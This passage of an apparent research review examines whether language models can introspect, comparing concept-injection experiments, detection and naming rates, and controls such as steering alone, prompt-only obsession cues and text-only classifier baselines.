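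Success rose from 0.4% to 70% across all four injection strengths, which is a very large gain. This is a fairer comparison than the headline improvement from 0.4% to 85%, because the 0.4% covers 240 trials at all four strengths, while the 85% covers only the best strength. The 85% also comes from only 20 concepts, which the model had not seen in training, so its 95% interval runs from 64% to 95%. False alarms fell from 4 in 60 control trials to none.

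For the new concepts, the model detected 95% of injections at every strength. Naming fell from 85% at the lowest strength to 55% at the highest, partly because the model began to repeat itself. According to Macar and colleagues, later work by Fonseca Rivera and Africa achieved 95.5% detection and 71.2% naming in a larger model.

Fonseca Rivera argues that the trained model meets Lindsey's condition about order, because it reports detecting a concept before naming it. But the training examples always use that order, so the order is no longer evidence about how the model reached its answer. The model has learned to translate vectors into words, much as an Activation Oracle does. That ability could be useful to an auditor, but it is little evidence of whether ordinary models notice their own states.

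### How often steering alone produces the name

A concept vector promotes its own word in almost any context, so a model may name the concept correctly even when it isn't asked about injected thoughts. An evaluator can test this by injecting the same vector and asking an ordinary question that invites a one-word answer. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *Did I See It or Think It?* on six models that accept both images and text. They showed each model a plain grey image and, as the control question, asked for the first word that came to mind.

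| Model | Detected the injection | Named the concept when asked about injected thoughts | Named it under steering alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The sixth model did not follow the control question's format. Both naming columns count only exact matches, but the first is stricter because the model also had to report the injection without claiming to see the concept in the image.

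Only Gemma named the concept more often when asked about injected thoughts, which is good evidence that its reports involve more than a tendency to write the injected word. Qwen3-VL-8B, by contrast, detected most injections but could rarely name them, and it reported random vectors only 9% of the time. It would seem the most introspective of the six models if ranked by yes-answers, but would be near the bottom if ranked by correct names.

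The control question could be closer to the real one. Asking for "the first word that comes to mind" may bring out a habitual word more strongly than asking for a concept does. Asking the model to guess which concept the experimenter has chosen would be more like the real task, but wouldn't require the model to report on itself.

Even Gemma often gave the wrong source for a concept it had identified. It reported seeing the injected concept in the grey image in 22.7% of trials, and in 51% when the injection was twice as strong. Showing Gemma a picture of another object reduced correct reports from 34.7% to 2.7%, by a slightly more lenient count. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected a concept into the part of Gemma's input that represents the image, it often reported seeing the object but almost never reported an injection.

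The false-alarm rate also depended on the prompt. In 972 trials without an injection, Gemma reported one three times. With a differently worded prompt and pictures of objects, it reported an injected thought 93% of the time when there was none. For example, it reported "loyalty" after a picture of a dog.

Asking Gemma about the injection before asking what it saw reduced correct reports to zero. But the concept was still available. When the researchers added a direction that promotes reports of injection, Gemma again identified 38.7% of the concepts, with one false alarm in 12 trials.

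### The prompt-only control

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to these experiments. In Lindsey's design, a model's state is unusual in exactly the trials where the experimenter injects a concept. A model that can detect only that its state is unusual will therefore answer just as well as one that can detect an injection.

To separate the two, the experimenters added trials in which the unusual state came from the text, with no injection. Before the usual instructions, they wrote that the model was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's result, detecting a fair number of injections with few false alarms on ordinary prompts. But both models also frequently reported an injection when the prompt only described an obsession.

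Those models could choose only between an injection and no injection, and with only those options a confused person might also call the prompt an injected thought. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still did little better than chance and mostly chose the answer about its activations. Qwen mostly chose the answer that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result in the original test but also failed this one.

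A result from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they injected a concept into Qwen, it detected the change about as well when they falsely told it that they had fine-tuned it towards a concept as when they correctly described the injection. It seems to have registered a change without identifying what kind.

Singh and colleagues raise a different objection to a second type of test, which Ji-An and colleagues had used. Ji-An and colleagues computed a label for each sentence from a model's activations, showed the model some labeled sentences, and asked it to predict the labels of new ones. The model often succeeded, apparently because it could access the activations used to compute the labels.

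A classifier that sees only the sentence might predict the labels as well as the model does. Singh and colleagues trained one on the average of the words' embeddings, taken before any layer had processed the text. For labels based on the main direction of variation in the activations, this classifier matched or beat the model. When they replaced another set of labels with ones based on an arbitrary direction, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

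The same problem appears in a study of conflicts between what a model knows and what a prompt tells it. The study's labels described how strongly the model held each belief. A classifier given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", correctly predicted 57% and 50% of two sets of labels for Gemma-3-27B, compared with 48% and 42% for Gemma itself.

This is the text baseline from the experiments on factual questions, applied to self-reports. It shows that success on these tests does not require access to activations, though a model could still have used them. The failure on arbitrary labels is weaker evidence against access, because a model that can use its activations might still fail to learn an arbitrary rule from a few examples.

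### Whether detecting an anomaly is enough

Singh and colleagues accept that injection tests require access to something internal. The text is identical in trials with and without an injection, so no reader could tell them apart. Lederman and Mahowald count such access as introspection, even if the model detects only that something is unusual. By that definition, the evidence for introspection is fairly good, at least for the models and settings with the best controls.

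Singh and colleagues use a stricter definition, close to Lindsey's condition that a model must represent the fact that it is in a state. Their example is a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector gets too long. Its reports could be accurate and depend on the vector, but few people would say the program monitors itself. The circuit in Gemma is more complicated, since it responds to many directions, but it could still be a detector of this kind.

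Part of the dispute is about the word "introspection", since Lindsey does not claim to have demonstrated that condition and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that a model can report an intervention. But the prompt-only control is also a problem for this narrower claim. If a model says yes equally often after an injection and after a strange prompt, a yes has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not favor either explanation.

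If an auditor reads the prompt and finds it ordinary, a model's "yes" when asked whether a concept was injected is some evidence that something other than the prompt changed its activations. The evidence is much weaker if the conversation is long or strange, or contains instructions to dwell on a subject. The auditor would need controls with similar text and no injection.

Passing the three-way test would not settle the stricter question either, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest checking whether a supposed signal for "my processing is abnormal" responds to different kinds of abnormality, and whether the model uses it for anything else, such as becoming more cautious. Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to this kind of check. He put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 usually called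 it an accident. When he also injected "bread" into the activations before that word, the model more often said the word was intentional. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting "bread" only after the reply, did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended on whether an earlier internal state matched the word, which a general sense that something was odd would not explain.

### Explanations and the human parallel

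In that experiment, the model also explained why it had said "bread", but it invented the explanation, since the word came from the experimenter. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports similar behaviour in people. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. Nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

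Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with plausible theories instead of observing what caused it. Observers who only hear a description of the situation tend to give the same reasons. Evaluators can make a similar comparison by giving a model's transcript to another model and asking it to explain the first model's behaviour. If the two explanations agree, the first model's explanation may not depend on any special access to its own internal states.

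Lederman and Mahowald compare their results to Nisbett and Wilson's account, because the models detect that something has happened and then make up what it was. The parallel is loose, because Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people can observe the causes of their behaviour but accepted that they usually know what they are thinking about. The models often misidentified the injected concept itself. The comparison fits the models' explanations better, such as the claim that a thought felt "overly intense", which nobody has been able to check.

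| Part of the report | Best evidence for it | Main reason for doubt | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: "I notice an injected thought" | Few false alarms on ordinary prompts, reports that come before the concept, and a circuit in Gemma that affects the answer | Models mistake unusual prompts for injections, and Qwen accepts some absurd claims under injection | The same question after a prompt that pushes the concept, and absurd questions during an injection |
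| Naming: "It is about bread" | Gemma named 31.3% of concepts when asked about injected thoughts and 3.3% under steering alone | Four other models did worse than under steering alone, and wrong names are often defaults | The same injection with a question that does not mention injected thoughts |
| Explanation: "It stood out because nobody had mentioned food" | None of these experiments verified an explanation | Claude invented reasons for a word that the experimenter had supplied | An explanation from another model that sees only the transcript, and a change to the supposed cause |
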